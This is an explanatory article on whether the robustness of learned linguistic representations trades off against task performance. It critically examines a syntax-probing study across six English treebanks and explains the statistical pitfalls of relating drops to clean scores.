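# Does robustness of learned linguistic representations trade off against task performance across datasets?

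## What does it mean for a language representation to be robust, and for robustness to cost performance?

In natural language processing, a *representation* is the list of numbers (a vector) into which a model turns a word or a sentence. The model uses these vectors to translate, classify reviews or answer questions. Researchers can often recover linguistic information from them, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. A representation is *robust* with respect to such information if the information can still be recovered after someone alters the text in ways that should preserve it. Robustness costs performance if increasing it lowers the score on ordinary, unaltered text. "Trade-off" also refers to two looser patterns, and each of the three needs its own kind of evidence.

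### Words as vectors

The older type of representation gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method that became known as Word2Vec. It trains a very simple network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the vectors the network learns. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The relationships between vectors also show some regularity. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

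*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) produces the same type of vector by a different method, starting from counts of how often words occur near each other in a whole corpus (a large collection of text). In its corpus of six billion words, "solid" is about nine times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while "water" is almost as probable near one as near the other. GloVe fits the vectors to reproduce the logarithms of the counts.

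If each word has only one vector, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share it. Context-dependent representations remove this limit by computing a word's vector from the entire passage around it. To train the model BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) picked 15 percent of the words and word pieces in each passage at random, hid most of them, and had the network restore the picked ones from the text on both sides. Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) found that BERT had been trained far too little, and their model RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe. The "robustly" in RoBERTa's full title refers to that recipe, not to robustness in the sense above. The large language models behind today's chatbots mostly learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, and their internal vectors also depend on context.

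The difference from the older vectors is large. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors that BERT and two other models produce for the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's vectors.

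An engineer can use such a model in two ways. The first is *fine-tuning*, in which the engineer adds an output layer and keeps training the whole network on labelled examples of a task, which changes the representation. The second is to freeze the network and train only a small classifier on the vectors it produces.

### A sentence and its tree

Take the sentence "The cat chased a mouse". A *dependency tree* links each word to the word it depends on:

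```
chased
├── cat        (subject)
│   └── The    (determiner)
└── mouse      (object)
    └── a      (determiner)
```

"Chased" is the root. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the most widely shared scheme for drawing such trees. The scheme has 37 types of relation, and the root is normally the predicate of the main clause. A *treebank* is a corpus whose sentences come with their trees. One English treebank in this scheme holds 16,622 hand-annotated sentences from blogs, journals and other websites. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release.

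A tree also defines the distance between any two words as the number of links between them. The path from "The" to "mouse" has three links, because it goes through "cat" and "chased". Anyone who knows the distance between every pair of words can redraw the tree, except for the direction of its links, by joining the pairs at distance one.

### Reading the tree out of the vectors

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on frozen vectors to test whether they can recover some linguistic property. Some probes predict a word's part of speech, others the root of the sentence or the depth of its tree. The one that matters most for syntax is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built on the distances just described. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are a model's vectors for two words, the probe looks for one matrix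 *B*, the same for all sentences, such that

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between the two words in the tree.

The researchers fit *B* on sentences from a treebank. For a new sentence, they compute the distance between every pair of words and join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The share of the correct tree's links that appear in this tree is the *undirected unlabeled attachment score*, or UUAS. If the probe finds three of the four links in the cat sentence, its UUAS there is 0.75. The score doesn't depend on which end of a link is the head or on whether the link marks a subject or an object, though *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports it separately for each type of relation.

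Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for BERT and for an earlier contextual model, ELMo, but not for simpler baselines. The result also holds for larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues fitted structural probes to two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and recovered links far more accurately than they could from the raw vectors.

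A probe can score well even when the vectors encode little grammar. In the cat sentence, simply joining each word to the next would get three of the four links right. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that trained probes also link nearby words more readily, and that separating subject and verb by three words cut accuracy on that link by about 0.4. Part of the score may also come from what the probe itself learns, rather than from the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check in which researchers replace the correct labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well as before, its original score is weak evidence about the vectors. The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* also acknowledges that a probe tests only whether a model encodes the tree in a form that the probe can extract.

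### Changing the words, changing the meaning

Testing robustness means altering a sentence while holding something constant, and there are two quite different things to hold constant.

A *structure-preserving* perturbation changes a sentence's words but keeps its syntax tree. For example, "The cat chased a mouse" and "The lawyer chased a bus" have the same tree but describe different events. A *meaning-preserving* perturbation rewords a sentence but keeps what it conveys. "A mouse was chased by the cat" describes the same event as the first example, but its tree is different because "mouse" is now the subject and "was" and "by" have been added. Some edits preserve both structure and meaning, such as replacing "chased" with "pursued".

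Replacement words often come from synonym lists, which do not guarantee that the meaning survives. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) gives the example of a restaurant review in which "atmosphere" became "aura" and "food" became "nutrient". The automatic parser used in the paper gave both versions the same tree, although "good nutrient" is not a natural way to describe a meal. Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an extreme example of a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense.

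A fair perturbation preserves the correct output, so which perturbations are fair depends on the task. The correct output of a structural probe is the sentence's syntax tree, so an edit that keeps the tree is fair even if it makes the sentence odd. For a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, an edit has to preserve the label, whether or not it changes the tree. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) also distinguish preserving the label from preserving meaning, since adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage changes its meaning but may not change the answer to a question about it. They cite work in which a significant portion of the edits that researchers had assumed were harmless changed the correct label or left human raters disagreeing about it.

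### Robust vectors and robust answers

Wang and colleagues define a model's robustness as the share of answers it gets right on data that differ from its training data. The difference may come from deliberate perturbation or from a natural *distribution shift*, as when a model trained on news is tested on social media posts. The robustness of a representation is a separate quantity, which La Malfa and colleagues measure by how far a probe's score falls when the words change but the syntax is meant to stay the same.

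A model's linguistic representations can be fragile while its answers are robust, or the reverse. Suppose "aura" replaces "atmosphere" in a restaurant review. A classifier may still answer "positive" because the sentence still contains "loved" and "good", while a probe on its vectors recovers only half the syntactic links it found before. Or the probe may still recover the whole tree while the answer flips, because the classifier had relied on "atmosphere". Belinkov attributes this to how probing works. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, so the probe's success cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe found. In one experiment he reviews, every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the model's task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Evidence that a model's vectors are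 fragile is therefore at best indirect evidence that its answers are fragile, and vice versa.

### Scores and drops

The *clean score* is performance on the original inputs, and the *perturbed score* is performance on the altered ones. The *absolute drop* is the clean score minus the perturbed score, in points. The *relative drop* is the absolute drop divided by the clean score. A fall from 80 to 60 is an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25 percent. A fall from 50 to 35 is a smaller absolute drop (15 points) but a larger relative drop (30 percent), so which of the two looks more fragile can depend on the measure.

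Scores also have a *floor* that they can hardly fall below, often the score from guessing. For UUAS, the floor depends on sentence length. A random tree over *n* words contains any given link with probability 2/*n*, so guessing gives an average score of 0.4 on the five-word cat sentence and 0.1 on a twenty-word sentence.

### Three claims under one name

The *dataset-level* claim is that a single model loses more on the datasets where it scores higher. The *model-level* claim is that better models lose more than worse ones on the same dataset. The *training-level* claim is that training a model to be robust lowers its clean score. The usual method is *adversarial training*, in which the training data includes inputs altered to make the model fail.

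These invented figures show how the claims can part company:

| Model | Dataset | Clean score | Perturbed score | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | News | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Small | Reviews | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Large | News | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Large | Reviews | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Large, adversarially trained | News | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Large, adversarially trained | Reviews | 80 | 76 | 4 |

The dataset-level claim holds in every pair of rows because each model scores higher on news and its score drops more there. The model-level claim fails because the large model scores higher than the small one on both datasets and its score drops less on both. The training-level claim also fails, since adversarial training cut the large model's drop on news from 15 points to 6 and left its clean score at 90. If adversarial training had lowered that clean score to 86, the training-level claim would hold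 on news, with the first four rows unchanged.

To test the dataset-level claim, an experimenter keeps the model and the perturbation method fixed and compares clean scores with drops across datasets. This takes little work, but a few datasets give only a few data points, and datasets differ in sentence length, genre and annotation as well as in difficulty. Testing the model-level claim requires many models on one dataset. Ideally, all the models are tested on the same altered sentences, because if the experimenter searches separately for each model's worst case, the result also depends on the strength of the search. To test the training-level claim, the experimenter trains the same network twice on the same data, with and without the robustness method, and compares the clean scores. The perturbed score must also rise, since otherwise the method has not improved robustness.

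Only the last experiment tests a trade-off in the ordinary sense, where someone could choose more robustness and get lower performance as a result. A dataset-level pattern shows where a finished model loses most, but a better model or training method could still improve both robustness and performance.

La Malfa and colleagues observed that structure-preserving perturbations lowered scores most on the datasets where clean scores were highest. They took this as a sign that robust representation of syntax "may be at odds with performance".

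## What did the study of syntax probes find across six corpora?

La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska tested whether probes can still recover syntax from a model's vectors when words are changed. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) had argued that language researchers took their notion of robustness from work on images, and that it covers too few of the ways language varies. The syntax study first appeared in 2022 and was revised in 2023. It does not seem to have a journal or conference version. The University of Oxford's page on La Malfa's work, *Emanuele La Malfa*, lists it under 2022 without a venue.

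The earlier version of the study reports mainly linear probes and one replaced word per sentence, while the revision reports mainly non-linear probes and two replaced words. Both conclude that the syntax in these vectors is brittle. Each has only a few sentences on the idea that robustness might conflict with performance.

### Two definitions of robustness

The simpler definition concerns only the vectors. Let *ψ* be the model that turns a sentence *s* into vectors, and let *s*′ be a version of *s* with some words replaced and the syntax kept. The representation is *ε-robust* if

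dist(*ψ*(*s*), *ψ*(*s*′)) < *ε* for every such pair of sentences.

The distance can be the straight-line distance or a measure of the angle between the vectors. A smaller *ε* makes the requirement stricter.

The other definition brings in the probes. Let *f*ᵢ be the probe for task *i*, let *L*ᵢ be the loss in performance between the original and the altered sentence, and let *τ*ᵢ be the largest loss one is willing to accept. The representation is *syntactically robust* if, for every task,

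dist(*ψ*(*s*), *ψ*(*s*′)) < *ε* implies *L*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*ψ*(*s*)), *f*ᵢ(*ψ*(*s*′))) < *τ*ᵢ.

In other words, when the vectors hardly move, the probe's performance should hardly change.

Neither definition requires the probe to be right. A model that gave every sentence the same vectors would satisfy both, although no probe could read any syntax from it. The second definition restricts only pairs whose vectors are close together, so a model whose vectors changed greatly whenever a word changed would also satisfy it. The experiments avoid this problem because they record the loss in performance regardless of the distance between vectors.

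### Tasks, models and corpora

La Malfa and colleagues trained probes for four tasks:

- *Syntax reconstruction*: predict the distance in the tree between every pair of words.
- *Part-of-speech tagging*: label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.
- *Root identification*: find the word at the top of the tree.
- *Tree-depth estimation*: predict how many levels the tree has.

The study scored syntax reconstruction by UUAS and two other measures. The *same distance ratio*, or SDR, is the share of word pairs whose distance the probe predicts exactly. "The cat chased a mouse" has ten pairs, so a probe that gets eight right has an SDR of 0.8. The *Spearman correlation* compares only the order of the distances. It equals 1 if the probe ranks all pairs correctly from nearest to farthest, even if every predicted distance is wrong.

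For tagging, they converted the drop in accuracy into the number of words per sentence that the probe no longer tags correctly. They scored root identification by plain accuracy, and tree depth by both exact match and Spearman correlation.

The vectors came from Word2Vec, GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa compute their vectors in a stack of layers, and the earlier version takes them from the fifth and ninth layers. The revision uses the last, fifth-last and ninth-last layers instead.

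All six corpora are in English and come with syntax trees. They appear in the study's tables as TED, En-Universal, EWT, GUM, LinES and PUD. EWT is the large web treebank mentioned earlier, and TED consists of talks. GUM mixes many genres, LinES is the English side of an English–Swedish collection, and PUD has only 1,000 sentences, taken from news and Wikipedia.

Each probe was a fully connected three-layer network with roughly ten million parameters, much larger than the single matrix Hewitt and Manning used. Such a network needs an input of fixed size, so the researchers cut longer sentences to 20 words and padded shorter ones. They had also tried convolutional networks, which did badly, and recurrent networks, which did about as well as the fully connected ones but took more computation.

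### How the study altered the sentences

The main method has the name *coPOS*, for consistent part-of-speech substitution. It works as follows:

1. Take a sentence and fix a budget, the number of words to replace.
2. Replace that many words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, keeping each word's part of speech.
3. Repeat this to produce several altered versions of the same sentence.
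4. Run the probe on the original and on each altered version, and compute the drop for each.
5. Keep only the largest drop, and average these largest drops over all sentences.

Replacing words can change a sentence's syntax tree even when the parts of speech stay the same. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" modifies "ate", but if "anchovies" replaces "a fork", the phrase modifies "pizza". For the revision, the researchers therefore used Stanza, an automatic parser, to parse the sentences before and after a two-word replacement, and measured the distance between the two trees. Synonym replacement left the trees almost unchanged.

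Step 5 makes the result an estimate of the worst case. Suppose a probe recovers eight of the nine links in a ten-word sentence, then eight, seven, seven, eight and four in five altered versions. The average loss is 1.2 links, or 0.13 in UUAS, but the recorded loss is the largest one, four links, or 0.44. The recorded loss exceeds the average whenever the probe's errors vary between versions, and it tends to grow as more versions are tried. The code that La Malfa and colleagues released, which they describe as very preliminary, also has a setting for the average case.

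Two other methods serve as comparisons. In *coCO*, or context-consistent substitution, a language model picks a word that fits the surrounding text but may change the part of speech. The earlier version used BERT for this, and the revision used GPT-2. The second method, added in the revision, inserts random words. In Stanza's parses, both methods changed the trees noticeably more than synonyms did.

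### How far the scores fell

BERT did best on unaltered text, with a tagging accuracy of around 0.8 and a syntax-reconstruction score of around 0.7. RoBERTa came second. GloVe was surprisingly close behind for a method that ignores context, and Word2Vec came last.

Replacing a single word then lowered UUAS by these amounts. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the six corpora:

| Representation | Drop with linear probe | Drop with non-linear probe |
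|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |
| GloVe | 0.36 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, layer 5 | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.36 ± 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 0.42 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.12 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.45 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.13 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.28 ± 0.12 |

Changing one word caused these large losses even though the vectors barely changed. The cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed between 0.92 and 0.98. Substitutions chosen by BERT lowered scores about as much as synonyms did. With linear probes, for example, they lowered UUAS by 0.48 for BERT's fifth layer and 0.44 for its ninth.

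Only the linear column fits a model-level trade-off, with models that have higher clean scores also having larger drops, from Word2Vec at the bottom to BERT at the top. With non-linear probes, RoBERTa's fifth layer has the largest drop, and BERT's ninth layer has a smaller drop than GloVe. In root identification with linear probes, Word2Vec has the largest drop of all (0.62), although it was the weakest model.

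La Malfa and colleagues report that UUAS falls by more than 50 percent for every model and SDR by about 20 to 30 percent. The SDR figure roughly matches the absolute drops in their tables, which range from 0.19 to 0.28. The UUAS figure must be a relative drop, since no average absolute drop in the tables reaches 0.50. La Malfa and colleagues also conclude that a single replacement reduces the probes to guessing, which probably overstates the collapse. BERT's UUAS falls by about 0.45 from a clean score of about 0.7, leaving 0.25. Guessing would score 0.25 on an eight-word sentence but only 0.1 on a twenty-word one.

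The revision reports smaller drops even though it replaces two words. Synonyms lowered UUAS by 0.161 for BERT's last layer, about a third of the linear-probe drops in the earlier version. The layer, the probe and the number of replaced words all changed between versions, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

Allowing more words to be changed did little further damage. The earlier version tested budgets of one, five and ten words, and most of the drop in probe performance came with the first word. If the probes really were at chance after one change, this would be easy to explain, because their performance could not fall much further. If they were still well above chance, something about changing any word at all must account for most of the drop.

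### Changing the vectors themselves

In two further experiments the researchers altered the representations before probing them.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and continued long after the model had begun to memorise its training examples. The probe's syntax scores declined during fine-tuning but did not collapse, even under heavy overfitting. Accuracy on the reviews did not reveal this decline, and loss on held-out reviews was a better indicator. Training for a task thus reduced the amount of syntax the probe could recover from the model. This differs from a trade-off with robustness, because the researchers were not trying to make the model robust.

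The other experiment comes closer. It used *counter-fitting*, which adjusts finished word vectors so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. La Malfa and colleagues found that counter-fitted GloVe scored lower than ordinary GloVe on every task and corpus and was just as brittle, although moving synonyms together might be expected to protect against synonym replacement. Because robustness did not improve, the lost performance is not a training-level trade-off.

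The revision has one table for counter-fitted GloVe under synonym substitutions and another for the same vectors under GPT-2's substitutions, both with a budget of two words. The drops in the two tables are identical in every cell. The earlier version reports the same drops for synonyms with a budget of one word. Three different experiments would not agree to the last digit, so at least two of the labels must be wrong.

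### The highest-scoring corpus

La Malfa and colleagues remark that robustness may be at odds with performance in their discussion of syntax reconstruction. In the earlier version, they name one corpus, EWT, where the probes had performed best and where UUAS and SDR fell the most. They then write that the same considerations hold for tagging, but the rest of that sentence is about accuracy falling to the level of guessing, so it is unclear whether they also mean the pattern across corpora.

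The revision states the idea more firmly near the end, in a passage of hypotheses about why good performance "comes at the cost of brittleness", as if the experiments had established that it does.

The evidence for the pattern is thin. Clean scores for each corpus appear only as bars in the figures and in the logs released with the code, and the researchers do not report whether clean scores correlate with drops. The pattern rests on one corpus having both the highest clean score and the largest drop. With six corpora, this would happen by chance one time in six if scores and drops were unrelated. Repeating the comparison with four types of vector adds less evidence than it seems to, because the sentences and trees are the same each time. A high clean score also leaves more room to fall.

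The mean drop across corpora was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so some corpora must have lost considerably more than others. With non-linear probes, replacing one word reduced the number of correct tags per sentence for BERT's fifth layer by an average of 0.84, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Six corpora can hardly produce a spread that large around so small a mean unless one of them accounts for nearly the whole loss, though the table does not identify which one.

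Only the tables for counter-fitted GloVe list drops corpus by corpus:

| Corpus | UUAS | SDR | Correct tags lost | Root accuracy | Depth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 0.09 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| En-Universal | 0.30 | 0.24 | 9.5 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| EWT | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.0 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GUM | 0.33 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| LinES | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| PUD | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.7 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

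(The UUAS figure for PUD is printed with a stray "0." and is probably 0.06.) EWT ranks first by a wide margin on root identification and tree depth, second on UUAS, just behind GUM, and fifth on SDR. However, the researchers singled it out for its results on UUAS and SDR. They were discussing different vectors, and the doubt about the labels applies here too, so the table cannot refute their claim. But it does suggest that which corpus looks most fragile can depend on the measure.

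The corpora also differ in ways that could raise or lower scores and drops together. If the researchers trained a separate probe on each corpus, the PUD probe would have had far fewer training sentences than the EWT probe. It would probably recover less syntax to begin with, so its scores would have less room to fall. PUD has the smallest UUAS and SDR drops in the table, and this difference in training data could explain them without any trade-off between robustness and performance.

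### How much of the drop comes from the probe

Word2Vec and GloVe allow a simple check on where the damage arises. Their vectors ignore context, so replacing one word in a sentence changes only that word's vector. Yet after one replacement, the GloVe tagging probe lost about eight correct tags when linear and seven when non-linear. At least six of those tags belonged to words whose vectors had not changed.

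Those errors must come from the probe rather than the representation. The probe takes in the whole sentence at once, so one unfamiliar vector can disrupt its predictions for every word.

A probe like Hewitt and Manning's would behave differently, because it computes each distance from the vectors of just two words. A twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, and each word is in 19 of them. With fixed word vectors, replacing one word could therefore make at most a tenth of the distances wrong, so SDR could drop by at most 0.10. The limit is higher for shorter sentences and reaches 0.25 at eight words. La Malfa and colleagues measured a drop of 0.24 for GloVe with linear probes. A pairwise probe would produce a drop that large only if the sentences averaged about eight words and it got nearly every affected distance wrong.

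The argument is weaker for BERT and RoBERTa, since replacing one word also changes the vectors of the others. But the type of probe made an even larger difference with these models. A linear probe on BERT's fifth layer lost 8.0 correct tags per sentence, while a non-linear one lost 0.84. The researchers nevertheless describe the two types of probe as equally brittle, which may be fair for root identification but is wrong for tagging.

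If the drops measured how well a model retains syntax, replacements that disturb the tree should do much more harm than replacements that keep it. For BERT's last layer and two replaced words, random words lowered UUAS by 0.179 and synonyms by 0.161. That gap of 0.018 is small compared with the variation between corpora, which has a standard deviation of 0.083 for random words. La Malfa and colleagues call the results of the methods comparable and take the agreement as further support for brittleness. But the agreement fits at least as well with a probe that is less accurate after any unexpected word.

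The comparison has a flaw, because the two drops may come from different probes. The caption of the random-word table mentions linear probes, while the revision's main results use non-linear ones. The caption may be left over from the earlier version. Word2Vec's drop was 0.139 with random words. In the earlier version, its drop with one synonym was 0.142 with a non-linear probe and 0.236 with a linear one, so the random-word figure seems more likely to come from a non-linear probe.

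Other researchers have found smaller losses with a test that seems harsher. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, grammatical but nonsensical sentences lowered one probe's UUAS by an average of 15.4 points, compared with the 45 points that BERT's linear probe lost in the six-corpus study after a single synonym substitution.

### The correlation that did not fall

With linear probes and one word replaced by a synonym, one measure, the Spearman correlation for syntax reconstruction, fell by only 0.001 to 0.005, depending on the model. Taken at face value, this means the probes still ranked the pairs of words from near to far almost as well as before.

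La Malfa and colleagues set the measure aside for two reasons. First, they give an example of two clearly different trees over four words whose distances still have a correlation of 0.65. Second, they found that replacements lowered the predicted distances by different amounts for different words, so adding a constant would not restore the tree.

The example shows that the tree can change even when the correlation is high. However, a correlation of 0.65 is 0.35 below a perfect one, and the measured falls were about a hundredth of that or less. The second reason is also hard to reconcile with the drop in UUAS. The tree that Hewitt and Manning's procedure draws depends only on which pairs are nearer than others, so it stays the same if that order does. For UUAS to fall by 0.4 while the overall order stays the same, nearly all the reordering would have to be among the closest pairs. Alternatively,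 the study may have computed UUAS differently, for instance by counting a link wherever the predicted distance rounds to one. A general downward shift in the distances could then greatly lower the score without changing the order.

Padding could also be responsible. A ten-word sentence has 45 pairs of words, but after padding to 20 positions it has 190. The appendix that describes the padding does not state whether pairs with filler count towards the scores. If they do, about three quarters of the pairs in that sentence are filler. A probe could handle those without learning any grammar, and they would keep the correlation high whatever happened to the real words. They would also raise the clean SDR and shrink its drop, especially in corpora with short sentences, so differences between corpora could partly reflect sentence length.

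Cutting long sentences at 20 words causes a smaller distortion. A word near the end may depend on a word that was cut, which can split the correct tree into separate pieces.

### Why the researchers think syntax collapses

La Malfa and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis to start a discussion. They point out that vectors with hundreds of dimensions become hard to tell apart, and that so many dimensions make it easy to draw a boundary that fits the training sentences but fails on slight variations of them. They also appeal to a general trade-off between robustness and performance to explain why overfitted probes are frail.

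They suggest from this that the syntax found with probes emerges when a probe fits a fixed set of sentences to their trees. Rich vectors make a good fit possible, but the fit fails as soon as the words change. People, by contrast, can easily use new words in familiar grammatical structures.

This account agrees with the results for GloVe and Word2Vec, where most of the lost tags belonged to words with unchanged vectors. It also limits what the study can support, because a ten-million-parameter probe that has overfitted its training sentences would be fragile whether or not the vectors are. The researchers did stop training once a probe began to overfit, but that only guards against doing badly on new sentences of the usual kind, not on sentences chosen from several versions for the damage they do.

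Retraining the probes would help separate the two possibilities. One could replace words in the training sentences too, keep their trees, and fit a new probe to the same frozen vectors. If this probe remained accurate on altered sentences it had never seen, the vectors must have contained the syntax. If it still failed, even with enough data and a suitable design, the case that the vectors lack the syntax would be much stronger.

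## Would the highest-scoring datasets show the largest drops anyway?

They often would, because the drop is calculated from the clean score. Clean scores and drops therefore tend to rise together even if robustness and performance are unrelated.

### The clean score is part of the drop

Let *C* be a dataset's clean score and *P* its perturbed score, so that the absolute drop is *C* − *P*. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Across a set of datasets, the covariance of clean score and drop is

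Cov(*C*, *C* − *P*) = Var(*C*) − Cov(*C*, *P*).

Dividing by Var(*C*) gives 1 − *β*, the slope of the line that predicts the drop from the clean score. Here *β* is the slope of the line that predicts the perturbed score from the clean score. The drop grows with the clean score when *β* is below 1, meaning that each extra point on the original text predicts less than one extra point on the altered text.

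Most perturbations that do any harm will have this effect. Suppose a model keeps 70 percent of its score on every dataset. Then *β* is 0.7, and the drop is always 30 percent of the clean score, so the drop and the clean score have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet the model is equally fragile on every dataset, in the sense that it loses the same share of its score.

In the extreme case, every dataset falls to the same perturbed score, or floor. Cov(*C*, *P*) is then zero and the drop is the clean score minus a constant, so the correlation is again exactly 1. In the six-corpus study, La Malfa and colleagues found that the probes' performance on altered sentences fell in some cases to about the level of guessing. If that happened on every corpus, and guessing scored the same on each, the corpus with the highest clean score would show the largest drop. In practice, guessing scores higher on short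 sentences, which weakens the relationship but doesn't remove it.

In general, the correlation depends on two things: the correlation *ρ* between clean and perturbed scores, and the ratio *κ* of their standard deviations (perturbed over clean):

corr(*C*, *C* − *P*) = (1 − *κρ*) / √(1 + *κ*² − 2*κρ*).

If perturbed scores are spread as widely as clean scores but are unrelated to them, the correlation between clean score and drop is 0.71. That correlation rises to 0.89 if perturbed scores are half as spread out and correlate with clean scores at 0.8. Zero is therefore the wrong value to test it against.

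### What medical statisticians learned about change and starting point

Medical statisticians have argued about this problem for decades, because doctors often want to know whether the sickest patients improve most. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) note that many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported stronger effects in patients who started with higher pressure. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

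One reason is the shared term described above, which statisticians call mathematical coupling. Another is *regression to the mean*. A measured score is a true level plus some luck, and the highest-scoring dataset probably had good luck. If that luck doesn't recur when the perturbed score is measured, the drop looks too large. Suppose luck accounts for a tenth of the variance in clean scores, and the perturbation lowers every dataset's true score by the same number of points. The measured drop will still rise by about 0.1 points for each additional point of clean score. Blomqvist's correction removes this bias, but the researcher has to know how large the measurement error is.

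Regression to the mean is probably the smaller problem for the syntax probes. The researchers scored the same probe on original and altered versions of the same sentences, so an easy batch of test sentences or a lucky training run would raise both scores and have little effect on the drop.

In 1962 the statistician Peter Oldham proposed relating the change to the average of the two measurements instead of the first one. For drops, the covariance becomes

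Cov((*C* + *P*)/2, *C* − *P*) = (Var(*C*) − Var(*P*))/2,

which is zero exactly when scores are equally spread before and after the perturbation. Oldham's method thus tests whether the datasets' scores move closer together. Chiolero and colleagues warn that it can mislead when individuals differ a lot in how much they change, since such differences can widen the later spread on their own.

Passing Oldham's test doesn't show why the scores moved closer together. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) discuss a rule about stroke that closely resembles the dataset-level claim. Under this rule, most patients regain a roughly fixed share, about 70 percent, of the movement they could regain, so those with the worst impairment improve by the most points. Critics attribute the evidence to coupling. Goldsmith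 and colleagues reply that coupling alone can't make patients' scores less spread out at follow-up than they were at the start, so a shrinking spread points to a real effect. But they accept that a ceiling on the test would also shrink the spread. By the same reasoning, corpora whose scores bunch together after word substitution have really lost different numbers of points, but a floor on the scores could be the whole reason.

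Relative drops have the same problem, because they are also calculated from the clean score. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) extends to percentages the work on absolute change that Tu had earlier reviewed with Mark Gilthorpe. If every case loses the same percentage, the standard deviation divided by the mean stays the same, so Tu compares that ratio before and after. In one of Tu's examples, 47 gum lesions had a correlation of 0.35 between the initial depth of the pocket and the percentage by which surgery reduced it. The expected correlation with no real relationship was 0.63, so the data indicated that deep pockets improved by a smaller percentage, even though the positive correlation suggested a larger one.

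### Worst cases and six corpora

Searching for the worst case makes the drop depend more heavily on the clean score. Suppose that in every dataset, each altered version of a question has a 5 percent chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, independently of the others. With one altered version per question, a dataset with a clean score of 80 loses 4 points and one with a clean score of 40 loses 2. If the experimenter instead tries twenty versions and counts an answer as lost when any of them makes it wrong, the chance of losing a right answer rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and the two datasets lose 51 and 26 points. The difference between their drops grows from 2 points to about 26, even though the chance that any one version changes a right answer is still 5 percent in both.

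A sentence's UUAS changes in steps rather than flipping from right to wrong, but a similar effect is likely. A sentence whose tree the probe recovers completely has more correct links to lose than one whose tree it mostly misses, so keeping the most damaging of several versions can lower its score further.

Six corpora are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 0.99. The observed correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.96 to stand out from 0.71, the value expected when clean and perturbed scores are equally spread and unrelated. The one-in-six chance that the best corpus, EWT, would also have the largest drop assumed that clean scores and drops were unrelated, which is usually false because of coupling. With just two corpora, if clean and perturbed scores are independent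 and equally spread, the corpus with the higher clean score has the larger drop three times in four, instead of the one time in two expected if clean scores and drops were unrelated.

### One set of scores, several rankings

On three invented datasets, a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 60, from 70 to 45 and from 50 to 30. For the row on chance, the questions have four options, so guessing scores 25.

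| Measure of loss | 90 → 60 | 70 → 45 | 50 → 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop (points) | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Relative drop | 33% | 36% | 40% |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 46% | 56% | 80% |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.79 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Drop in Cohen's *h* | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The highest-scoring dataset shows the largest drop in points, log-odds and Cohen's *h*, but the smallest drop by the two measures that express the loss as a share. All five measures are calculated from the same six scores.

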